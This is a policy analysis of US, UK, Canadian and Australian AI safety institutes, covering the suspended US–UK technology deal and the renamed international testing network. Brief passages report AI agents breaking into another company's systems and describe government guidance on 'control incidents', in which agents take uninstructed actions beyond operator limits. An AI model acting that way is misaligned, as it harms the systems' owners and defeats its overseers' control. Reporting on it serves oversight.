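According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both institutes tested several versions of the system that Anthropic uses to detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. Each institute worked under a separate agreement with the company.

It is unclear how much of this work was joint. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says that the US institute's evaluations "were completed in partnership with" the British one. OpenAI's account suggests instead that the institutes divided the work, with the Americans on computer security and the British on biology, and there seems to be no joint technical report like those on Sonnet and o1. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*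 called the collaboration successful and said it underscored the value of the partnership with the United States. Both institutes had reason to present the collaboration warmly, but the companies did change their products as a result. The work also came three months after the US institute was renamed, which might have ended such collaboration.

Britain's AISI was finding weaknesses in American products at British expense. Britain could in principle threaten to withdraw this service if the US institute closed, but doing so would leave AISI with little to do, because it exists to examine the most advanced models and nearly all of those are American.

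### The clause in the Technology Prosperity Deal

Trump and Starmer signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology, with shorter passages on telecommunications and research security. American companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain at the same time, mostly in AI infrastructure.

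The text of the deal, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, mentions the institutes in the last of eight points on AI, after joint research programmes, a partnership on AI for space and the promotion of AI exports. The two governments intend to advance the partnership between the institutes "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". They list three kinds of work: moving towards best practices in metrology (the science of measurement) and standards for AI models, improving understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchanging staff.

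The table compares the clause with the British government's summary of the 2024 memorandum.

| | Memorandum of April 2024 (summary) | Deal of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Commerce secretary and technology secretary | President and prime minister |
| Shared methods | A shared approach to evaluating models | Best practices in metrology and standards |
| Joint tests | At least one, on a publicly accessible model | None specified |
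| Staff | Explore exchanges | Exchange talent |
| Sharing information | Across all the institutes' activities, within law and contracts | Not mentioned for the institutes |
| Other countries | Develop similar collaborations | Not mentioned for the institutes |
| Link to trade | None | Takes effect alongside progress on a trade deal |
| Ending it | No terms in the summary | Written notice, normally 180 days if no date is agreed |

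The governments kept the scientific core and made the wording on staff exchanges slightly firmer. They dropped the joint test, which the institutes had already run, and the general intention to share information, which had been the most useful part in practice for two bodies testing the same confidential models. They also removed the word "safety" from the clause and added "innovation".

The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* listed the institutes first among the AI items and said the deal "strengthens and refocuses" their partnership. "Refocuses" is accurate, but whether the deal strengthens the partnership depends on whether a president's signature matters more than the missing details.

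The deal is no more binding than its predecessor. The governments state that it creates no legally binding obligations and does not commit them to spend money. They also say it is not intended to affect existing agreements between them, so the 2024 memorandum presumably continued alongside it.

The connection with trade is new. In May 2025 the two countries had agreed an Economic Prosperity Deal, one of the first agreements Trump made after threatening most of the world with tariffs. Under the September text, the technology deal becomes operative "alongside substantive progress" in formalising and implementing the May deal. The governments did not define substantive progress or say who would judge it. In effect, either side could decide there had been too little progress and stop without giving the 180 days' notice.

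### The suspension

Officials confirmed on Monday 15 December that the United States had suspended implementation of the technology deal within three months of agreeing to it, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses 'historic' technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, had called the deal "game-changing" in September. On 16 December he wrote on X that Britain must make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before it could resume.

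He did not say what progress would look like. Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* cites a Financial Times report that American officials were frustrated by Britain's unwillingness to address non-tariff barriers, especially its rules on food and industrial goods. The New York Times had written of "broader disagreements". ITPro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* took this to refer partly to Britain's digital services tax, and added that Trump reportedly disliked the Online Safety Act, which requires internet companies to protect users from harmful content. None of these complaints concerned how either country tested AI models.

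The digital services tax is a 2 per cent levy on what large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users. It raises around £800 million a year, about sixteen times the annual budget CSIS gave for the British institute. A British government would give up that much revenue only because of tariffs, not to save a clause about metrology and staff exchanges.

Britain's response was mild. A spokesman for Starmer said it was "natural and normal" for countries to put their own interests first, and the government said it looked forward to resuming work as soon as possible. Peter Kyle, who had renamed the British institute in February and had since become business and trade secretary, was handling the trade talks. He had been in Washington the week before the suspension became public, and the two sides had agreed to continue negotiating in the new year.

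The institutes seem to have kept working. Press accounts describe a halt to implementing the deal but mention no halt to testing. Two months later, on 13 February 2026, NIST and its British counterpart both published the findings of a Network meeting, and NIST said that the US institute would stay active in the Network's discussions. This is good evidence that the multilateral work continued, but weaker evidence that the two institutes kept up their confidential testing, which could have slowed that winter without outsiders noticing. Still, the suspension did not require them to stop testing, since the companies' agreements and the 2024 memorandum did not depend on the deal.

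Talks on the deal restarted in February 2026, at first mainly about civil nuclear power and fusion, according to Miller (2026), in *US-UK tech prosperity deal talks resume with focus on nuclear and fusion*. In late October, Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, described the deal as only partly revived, with the tax and the online safety rules still unresolved. By then companies had abandoned some of the promised investments, and the United States had threatened 100 per cent tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. The government of Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, said it was willing to discuss the tax, though Politico understood that it wanted to replace the tax with a global arrangement rather than simply scrap it.

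### Who could use the deal against whom

On paper, the deal improved the US institute's position. Until September, that position had rested on a Commerce Department decision, but now the president had signed a document that called for advancing a partnership with the institute and so presupposed its existence. An official who wanted to close it would have had to explain the closure to the White House. The institute's staff could also cite the deal when they argued for money or posts, and NIST's announcement of 25 September, a week after the signing, repeats much of the partnership clause almost word for word. But the deal could at most have made a later closure more awkward. It does not explain why the institute survived the first half of 2025, because Lutnick had decided to keep it three months before the deal.

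If Washington had closed the institute in January 2026, Britain might not have been able to make the closure more awkward. British ministers could have pointed to the clause, but American officials could have replied that the deal was on hold until Britain changed its food rules. Britain could have threatened to walk away, but the threat would have carried little weight because Britain was publicly trying to revive the deal.

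BISI's *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* describes this as a case of "asymmetric dependencies". Britain needed the deal to show that it was still attractive to investors after leaving the European Union, while the United States saw Britain as one partner among many. This meant that only the United States could risk tying the deal to other disputes. The suspension also served as a warning to France, Italy, Spain and other countries with digital services taxes, so it benefited the United States even if Britain conceded nothing.

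A larger agreement gives the weaker partner more supporters in the stronger country, but it does little to protect a small clause if the two sides can restart the parts they want separately. The companies that had promised to build data centres in Britain, and the American agencies that wanted nuclear and quantum cooperation, all had some interest in preserving the deal. In theory they might have defended everything in it, including the clause on the institutes, but in practice they had no need to defend that clause. The BBC reported that the investment plans were probably unaffected by the suspension, so the companies could get what they wanted without the deal, and when talks resumed, they began with nuclear energy.

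The linkage did little to harm or protect the institutes, because their daily work rested on other arrangements and Washington wasn't trying to hurt them. But it showed that the White House would risk a partnership between testing institutes over an unrelated dispute. Less than a year later, the United States had a more direct means of pressure. It made British pre-release testing of American models depend on White House approval, then allowed the testing again, as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported.

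### San Diego and the end of the American chair

The Network held its last meeting of the year in San Diego in the first week of December, shortly before the suspension. The US institute, which had been missing from the joint tests, hosted it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says members met there with companies and other technical organisations to discuss automated evaluations, in which software runs and scores the tests.

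In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agree that testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, read transcripts to catch faults, report uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. These recommendations are sensible and not very surprising, given that Singapore's mathematics score rose by six points after debugging in 2024. The members left harder questions open, including how much testers should publish when their methods could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

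At the same meeting, the members confirmed that the Network would be renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and that Britain would be its "Network Coordinator". The UK government announced both changes on 9 December in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which listed the same ten members as before, including the United States.

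The US institute became the first chair in November 2024, and by July 2025 the members knew that Britain would take over after November. The US did not walk out. It seems to have completed a one-year term, although the exact end date isn't on record and no published rule sets the length. The handover was also unrelated to the suspended deal, since the members had planned it two months before the deal existed. The new title of coordinator may matter a little, because it sounds less like a leader than "chair" does, and a government that dislikes taking direction from international bodies may find it easier to accept.

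One reading of the new name, reflected in the headline of MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025), is that the Network is moving away from safety. Some members had blocked a new name in July but gave way by December. In 2024 the Network had issued a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced systems. After meeting in San Diego, its members listed as an open question whether evaluations should use "risk models" at all, meaning accounts of how the thing being measured could lead to harm. The American aims NIST describes are hardly those of a neutral scientific forum either. It says the US institute takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will go on advocating for American interests. Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators*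 had already concluded from the institute's new tasks that it was interested "in capture" rather than collaboration.

On the second reading, the members dropped a word from the Network's name and kept the United States as a member. The work changed less than the name. The joint exercises had been about testing methods from the start, and participants in the third one, months before the renaming, said they cared more about methods than about the models' results. In November 2024, Stephanie Haven had advised the Network to present itself as a place to exchange testing methods if it wanted to survive Trump's presidency, and the new name does almost exactly that. The United States was still a member in February 2026, although it planned that year to leave 66 other international bodies.

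The second reading fits the testing work better, while the first fits the Network's stated purpose. No member has said publicly why the opposition of July ended, so it is not certain that any of them conceded to keep the United States in the Network. If so, the United States was influencing its partners, whereas an ally would need influence over the United States to defend an American institute. The concession may still have helped the US institute indirectly, by leaving the administration with a body it was willing to claim as its own. NIST now writes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation founded the Network in November 2024, although the Center did not get that name until more than six months later.

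## 2026: the US institute's new role and its allies' new agreements

By the start of 2026 the US institute had a new name and a new list of tasks, and had become an ordinary member of the Network after a year as chair. During the year it signed up more companies for testing, lost two directors and stopped publishing its test results. Its partners made new agreements with one another, most of which do not include it. Allied governments therefore had several occasions to defend the institute while they were learning to work without it.

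### More companies, fewer directors

On 5 May NIST announced testing agreements between the institute and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that government evaluators can test the companies' models before and after release. Developers often provide versions with weakened safeguards or none, so evaluators can test capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The count shows that companies kept cooperating after the change of president, but it doesn't measure how thorough each test was.

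The new agreements build on the institute's earlier ones, which NIST had renegotiated to match Howard Lutnick's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan. They allow testing in classified settings and let other agencies take part through the national security taskforce that the institute has chaired since November 2024. In August 2024 NIST said it would work closely with its British partner on the feedback it gave to OpenAI and Anthropic. Edwards mentions evaluators from across the American government but none from abroad. Classified findings can still reach London, Ottawa and Canberra through intelligence channels, but they would reach Nairobi or Singapore less easily. The more of this work the institute does in secret, the fewer members of the Network are likely to benefit from it.

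The institute was meanwhile short of money and leadership. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same figure the Center for AI Policy reported for 2024. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, put this at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In April the Commerce Department hired a director and fired him within days. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

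In August members of Congress began asking why the institute had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. For foreign partners this may be the most serious change of the year. Other institutes can use published evaluations to check their own results, and without them they depend on what the Americans choose to share in private. Outsiders can't tell whether private sharing continued. If it did, closing the institute would hurt the partners more than before, because they would lose information nobody else could give them. If it stopped too, they had already lost most of what a closure would take away. No allied government seems to have asked about the missing reports in public.

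### Congress tries again

Jay Obernolte, whose 2024 bill to give the institute a basis in law had lapsed, brought a new one to the House science committee on 25 June, and the committee approved it unanimously. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte said this was too little money and proposed $100 million, along with lifting a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. He withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers, and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to settle the funding later.

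Roll Call describes a debate about money, staff and the name, and doesn't mention allies. The bill may still benefit them, since Obernolte's 2024 version allowed the center to engage with its counterparts abroad. But foreign reliance on the institute evidently wasn't a prominent reason for the vote.

Obernolte was also working on a larger package with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June draft combined a statute for the institute with a ban on many state AI laws. It led to the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of the most advanced models. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from placing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). By linking the two, the sponsors made the institute's statute, which almost everyone supported, depend on one of the most disputed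 questions in American AI policy.

The November elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper report of 24 November, says Obernolte still hoped to pass a bill from the summer before the new Congress met on 3 January. The bill, probably the FRONTIER Act, would give the institute $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, the amount he had sought in June. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. At the beginning of December the institute still had no statute.

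Another bill would leave the institute open but could take away its main job. On 10 November Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make government reviews of the most advanced AI models compulsory and give them to the National Security Agency (NSA). President Trump's executive order of 2 June had told agencies to design a voluntary scheme, under which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "other trusted partners". If that phrase covers the UK institute, Britain could get access to a model up to a month after the US government does.

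MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains how the proposed reviews would work. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, and developers would give the NSA the model along with information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyber-attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer could generally release the model only after following the NSA's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline.

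If Congress passed this bill, the US institute could stay open while its most important work was done elsewhere. Britain might not mind much, given GCHQ's long relationship with the NSA. Kenya and South Korea could lose more, because an intelligence agency cannot work as openly with foreign scientists as a standards agency can.

### Closer to the White House

At the White House on 29 September, the heads of leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments to test their own models, hire independent auditors and give their boards a role in oversight. Trump had asked them for "tremendous self-policing". The US institute tests the same companies' models and would be an obvious body to check whether they keep these commitments, but ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

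Late that month Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. The institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in under three years. Its parent agency, NIST, also uses the new term in *Super intelligence* (2017), an overview page updated on 30 September 2026. The Pentagon renamed its AI office in November. Because the change applied across federal agencies, the new name is weak evidence about the administration's view of the institute, unlike the June 2025 renaming, which came with a new list of tasks.

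In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force with 120 days to recommend what the government should do about advanced AI. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force is to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards, and to review how companies report breaches. Much of this overlaps with the institute's work. Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* lists members from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office but none from the Commerce Department, though the list is incomplete.

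Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that the White House could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think the move could bring the institute more attention and money. For allies such as Britain, whose testers want an independent second opinion, a finding that political staff may have edited is less useful. But an institute close to the White House might be better placed to speak up for a foreign partner when officials there decide who may test American models.

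Although the institute had stopped publishing test results, which worried Congress, it was still producing guidance. On 16 October it published ten practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of AI agents, jointly with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes their definition of a "control incident", in which an agent "takes significant uninstructed actions" that break the limits its operator has set. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their set-up, and to start or resume a training run only once their leadership is satisfied with the risk assessment.

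As of the start of December 2026, nobody seems to have publicly proposed closing the institute or merging it into another agency. A committee had voted unanimously to support it, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give it more money and support. The bill that would give model reviews to the NSA and the informal line to the White House came closest to a threat. An ally that planned to object only if the institute was being closed would therefore have had no reason to object that year.

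### Britain turns to the "middle powers"

In April, tests by the UK institute showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, which drew the attention of other governments. On 28 April Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work and that Britain would cooperate on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. The aim was to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominate. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) adds that she did not want anyone to see this as weakening Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with Washington. The report explains her caution by noting that the five largest American cloud companies control about 70 per cent of the world's computing power for AI.

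Kendall said Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models when the institutes next met, in July. They met in Seoul, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed the Network's first guidance document. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, testers outside government and the companies that build the models. It advises them to decide what a test is for before choosing a benchmark, to use comparable settings and scoring rules, to keep adjusting prompts and tools until the model shows what it can do, and to record logs that help them find faults. Such guidance might have narrowed the gap between the British and American reading scores in the Network's first exercise.

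The US contributed to the document indirectly, because the members built on NIST AI 800-2. This is apparently the guidance on automated benchmark tests that the US institute had opened for public comment earlier in the year. NIST has published that guidance, so the other members could keep using it if the institute closed, but they would lose the people who revise it.

Other institutes wrote the papers that accompanied the guidance. Singapore's institute explained how to test a complete AI system, including its tools and users, whereas most methods test only the model. France's institute advised evaluators with little time or money to first identify the decision a test will inform, and to run quick checks before deeper ones. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should publish as much as they can and withhold only details that could help someone cause harm or cheat on the test, such as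 datasets on biological weapons or methods for defeating safeguards. A month later, Congress was asking why the US institute had stopped publishing its reports.

By September the allied projects were larger and more political. OpenAI had disclosed in the summer that its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower development. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, proposed a "technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations about it. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the new board would test models before release to check that they worked as intended. Such testing is the core work of a safety institute, but an international body would do it. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*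 reports that Solomon discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts on 22 September, and that no such body yet existed.

Solomon had also convened a meeting of ministers on 18 September. The British government calls them "like-minded", while Narcity says they were G20 ministers. "Like-minded" suggests a smaller group than the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Neither description shows whether an American took part.

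A few days later, during the UN General Assembly, 20 countries asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI models reached certain levels of capability. They included Canada, Germany, Finland, Norway, Ireland, South Africa and Turkey (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Trump told the Assembly the same day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Britain was apparently more careful than Canada. When its government later listed what the two countries had done for AI security, it credited Carney with signing the call, but for its own prime minister, Andy Burnham, it mentioned only a speech.

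Canada's national AI strategy gave the Canadian institute $50 million, and Canada and Germany together promised up to $300 million to LawZero, the non-profit through which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is trying to build safer AI, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026).

On 13 October Britain and Canada renewed an AI partnership from May 2024. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will develop compatible security standards and share more information, using "appropriate Five Eyes channels" for sensitive reports. (The Five Eyes are the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.) Their institutes will regularly exchange findings about the capabilities and risks of the most advanced models and the methods for testing them. The two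 governments are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, the same word Britain and the United States used for staff exchanges in April 2024. As written, Britain's agreement with Canada is therefore about as firm as its agreement with Washington was.

The table sets out what the public record shows about American involvement in these arrangements and in a China-related accord of November.

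| Date in 2026 | Arrangement | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April | Kendall's middle-power initiative | Outside the group; Kendall stressed that the relationship continued |
| July | Network meeting and guidance, Seoul | Member, with a NIST document as a basis; attendance unknown |
| 18 September | Ministers' meeting convened by Canada | No mention |
| 21–22 September | Call by 20 countries at the UN | No mention among the signatories; Trump opposed such control |
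| 22 September | G7 talks on a technology stability board | G7 member; participation unknown |
| 13 October | UK–Canada partnership | No mention, except as one of the Five Eyes |
| November | Nine-government accord on AI supply networks | Present |

The November entry comes from EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which relays a Financial Times report. The United States and its eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. The accord doesn't seem to cover model testing, but it shows the administration would still join allies in an AI agreement when it saw an American interest.

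### Asking Washington for security

The German Marshall Fund's early 2026 paper *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* had advised Europeans to work with that preference. It argued that the American retreat from AI safety was smaller than it looked. The administration had kept some Biden-era rules for risky uses of AI in government, told the US institute to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, and stayed in the Network. The term "AI safety" had become a political liability, but much of the work behind it had not. The paper therefore recommended that Europeans present joint projects to Washington as work on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy.

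The advice fits what the US institute did later in the year. Its October guidance, produced with two security agencies, deals with agents that escape their operators' control. Most researchers would call that a safety problem, but the institute presented the work as incident response. Britain had already put "security" in its institute's name, and its agreement with Canada uses the word throughout.

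Presenting joint work as national security persuades the US government to do only what it is already inclined to do. An ally that asks for cyber and biological testing is likely to get it. An ally that wants research on bias, or on labelling AI-generated content, which Lutnick left out of the institute's tasks in 2025, can't credibly present it as work on catastrophic risk. And once an ally has agreed that cooperation is about national security, it has little ground to object if Washington moves the work to the NSA.

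The German Marshall Fund paper also suggests bypassing the federal government and working with US states. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, and New York has a similar law. State officials have legal powers that the US institute lacks, and Europeans could exchange information with them, which would give allies another way to learn about American models without the institute's help. But this route is vulnerable because Trump signed an order in December 2025 against state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and the original FRONTIER Act would also have limited state laws.

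### Whether alternatives make allies stronger or less interested

All these arrangements could affect an ally's behaviour towards the US institute in opposite ways. They could give the ally leverage, because the party that can walk away from a negotiation usually gets better terms. If Britain, Canada, France and Germany can test models and write standards without the Americans, they can credibly tell Washington that they will do so unless it keeps its institute open and useful.

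But an ally that can walk away also has less to lose from a closure. Britain already had its own testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and it has since found partners who want to learn from it, so a British minister would have even less reason than before to start an argument about a closure.

Some invented numbers show how the two effects combine. Suppose the US institute is worth 10 to Britain, and alternatives would replace a share *s* of that value if it closed, so Britain would lose 10 × (1 − *s*). Suppose also that Washington takes objections more seriously from an ally with alternatives, so an objection succeeds with probability *s*/2. The expected gain from objecting is 10 × (1 − *s*) × *s*/2. With no alternatives this is 0, because the objection never works. It is 0.8 if alternatives would replace a fifth of the value, 1.25 if they would replace half, and 0.8 again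 at four-fifths. With complete alternatives it returns to 0, because Britain would lose nothing if the institute closed. If objecting also loses Britain American goodwill worth 1, it will object only when alternatives would replace between about 28 and 72 per cent of the institute's value. On these assumptions, the institute's best foreign defender is an ally whose alternatives would replace only part of that value.

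The calculation may give the bargaining argument too much weight, because it assumes that allies object more effectively when they have alternatives. Threatening to carry on without the Americans can work in a dispute inside the Network over its name or next project, where both sides still want to cooperate. It works much less well against a closure, because the allies would then have to carry on without the Americans anyway.

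The threat could still matter to officials who care about influence over standards. In 2024 the institute's supporters warned Congress that other countries would write the rules, and a capable group of allied institutes makes that warning more credible. But Washington could respond by sending someone from NIST, the State Department or the NSA to the meetings, which wouldn't protect the institute's independence or its published research.

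The events of 2026 fit the loss of interest better than the gain in bargaining power. The institute lost two directors within a few months, stopped publishing its evaluations and came under informal White House supervision, and no allied government is on record as objecting. No ally publicly used its new arrangements as a threat. Kendall instead reassured Washington about the middle-power initiative on the day she described it. She may have been more direct in private, but a threat to organise without the Americans is stronger when made in public, and she was speaking to a room full of reporters.

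Canada's silence about the US institute is more telling, because Canada had less goodwill to protect. It had walked out of trade talks with the United States in August, and in September it backed an international institution for AI just as Trump was denouncing the idea. If allies had kept quiet only for fear of offending Washington, Canada should have been the one to speak up. Instead, it put its effort into a new international board, its own institute and a partnership with Britain. This suggests that it either didn't consider the American office important enough to defend or didn't think defending it would work.

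These alternatives offer only partial protection, however. Britain's direct agreements did not prevent Anthropic's refusal over Claude Mythos 5.1 or the White House's temporary demand to approve British tests. A partnership with Canada could not have prevented them either, because an American company or the White House could withdraw any access Canada had to offer. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes a similar anxiety about American technology in general among European and other governments, which fear that Washington could shut off AI systems they rely on to force a diplomatic agreement. This fear has pushed them towards "digital sovereignty", or more control over the systems and infrastructure they use.

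The allies still depend heavily on the United States, but mainly on its companies and its president. A government in Britain's position has good reason to bargain hard for early access to models and for a warning when a test finds something dangerous. The allies have leverage, since the November accord shows that Washington wants their help protecting AI supply networks from China. No government has publicly made that help conditional on the future of the US institute.

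## What membership did for institutes outside the United States

Smaller members of the Network need it more than the United States does. Australia and Kenya have no leading AI developer of their own, and neither could easily build every test it might want. A promise to partners might therefore influence their governments more than it influenced the US government. It could lead a government to create an institute, discourage a later government from closing it, or keep the institute doing its original work. Australia is the best place to look for the first effect, because it joined the Network before it had an institute.

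### What Australia undertook at Seoul

Anthony Albanese's Labor government signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024, backing efforts to create safety institutes, research programmes or similar bodies. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they planned to share good practice and test data through their institutes "or other relevant institutions" (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). A signatory could use an existing body to meet the terms of either text.

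The Australian government seems to have read the texts that way. After the summit, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) announced that Australia would join the network and that the department would coordinate the work. The announcement did not mention a new institute. The other members accepted this arrangement. Australia contributed to both strands of the third joint testing exercise through CSIRO's Data61, the Gradient Institute, Mileva Security Labs and the University of New South Wales, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025). Australia had been a member for a year before it decided to create an institute.

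### How campaigners used the declaration

Australian campaigners treated the declaration as a much firmer promise. The advocacy group Australians for AI Safety publicised testimony to a Senate committee on AI and wrote that the signatories had "committed to" create or expand AI safety institutes. The group did not mention that research programmes and other bodies would also have counted. David Pocock, an independent senator, recommended an institute during the committee's inquiry, but neither major party took a position.

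The campaign grew before the 2025 federal election. EIN Presswire's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025) carried a statement, released on 24 March, that Australia was the only signatory that had not yet delivered. In the version Journal of Cyber Policy published under the same title, Greg Sadler, the group's coordinator, said that committing formally and then failing to act set "a dangerous precedent". InnovationAus used the phrase in the headline of *‘Dangerous precedent’*, published around the time of the federal budget. Good Ancestors, which coordinated the campaign, also prepared a scorecard of candidates' positions and created tools for voters to contact candidates who had not declared one.

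On 14 May, his first day as industry minister, Tim Ayres received an open letter from hundreds of experts and members of the public. By then the campaigners were saying outright, in EIN Presswire's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025), that Ayres's predecessor, Ed Husic, had promised at Seoul to create an institute. Husic may have made that promise in person, but it isn't in the texts his government agreed to.

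The claim that every other signatory had delivered is also doubtful. Germany and Italy signed the declaration, but neither brought its own institute to the Network. They delivered only if the EU's AI Office or some other existing body counts, and by that standard Australia could have pointed to its own department.

The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (April 2025) warned against breaking commitments to partners such as Britain, South Korea and the European Union while global norms were eroding. None of the three seems to have complained in public. Australians invoked the allies' interests instead, much as Moravcsik would expect when a government's domestic critics can rally around a conspicuous international commitment, though they made the text of that commitment sound stronger than it was.

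### The reasons the government gave

The government announced the institute on 25 November 2025, eighteen months after Seoul. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, justified it almost entirely on domestic grounds (Ayres and Charlton, 2025). The institute would evaluate new AI capabilities, advise on where the law needed updating and help keep Australians safe. They said it would work with the Network, but did not mention Seoul or any earlier commitment. Speaking the same day, Ayres (2025) used the word "commitment", but he was referring to a lasting commitment to ensure that government capability keeps pace with the technology.

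Officials had said a little more in private. In a brief for ministers that they cleared the day before the announcement, they wrote that the decision would "reaffirm Australia's commitment to collaborate with international partners on AI safety" as a signatory to the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris statements. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources later released the brief under freedom of information law as part of *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026).

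Officials had the Seoul commitment in mind and thought ministers would want to know that the announcement honoured it. But they described it as a commitment to collaborate, which Australia was already doing, and they presented the reaffirmation as a benefit of the decision without saying it was the cause. The department blacked out much of the brief, partly to protect Cabinet discussions and internal advice, so the redacted parts may contain a stronger reason.

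A week later the government published its National AI Plan. The chapter that covers the institute, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, includes a promise to "deliver on our existing international commitments" in a passage on working with other countries. The government's stated reason for the institute was again to respond to risks and harms at home.

A plausible domestic explanation for the timing is that the government had put off new rules and needed something else to offer on safety, and an institute with no powers was cheap and uncontroversial. Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget* that the institute replaced an advisory body, announced in 2024, that was expected to develop mandatory guardrails for AI. The new plan relied on existing laws instead. When asked on the day about Husic's work on mandatory rules, Ayres said he was building on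 it and then started talking about the institute.

The Seoul commitment explains the timing less well, since it had not changed in eighteen months. But it may help explain why the government chose an institute, because campaigners had spent more than a year telling the government that a responsible member of the group would have one. Some outsiders thought membership and having an institute were linked. The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a university research centre in Sydney, said the announcement confirmed Australia's 2024 commitment to join the Network. The law firm Bird & Bird wrote in *Australian Government to establish AI Safety Institute* (2025) that Australia "will also join" the Network, although it was a founding member.

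### What Australia built

The government gave the institute A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26 and A$7.9 million a year after that. It is a branch of the industry department, with teams for emerging risks, technical evaluation, advice to agencies and relations with regulators. It has no statutory powers, and a later minister could merge it into another branch without Parliament's approval. The permanent funding gives it some protection, since it continues unless a government decides to cut it.

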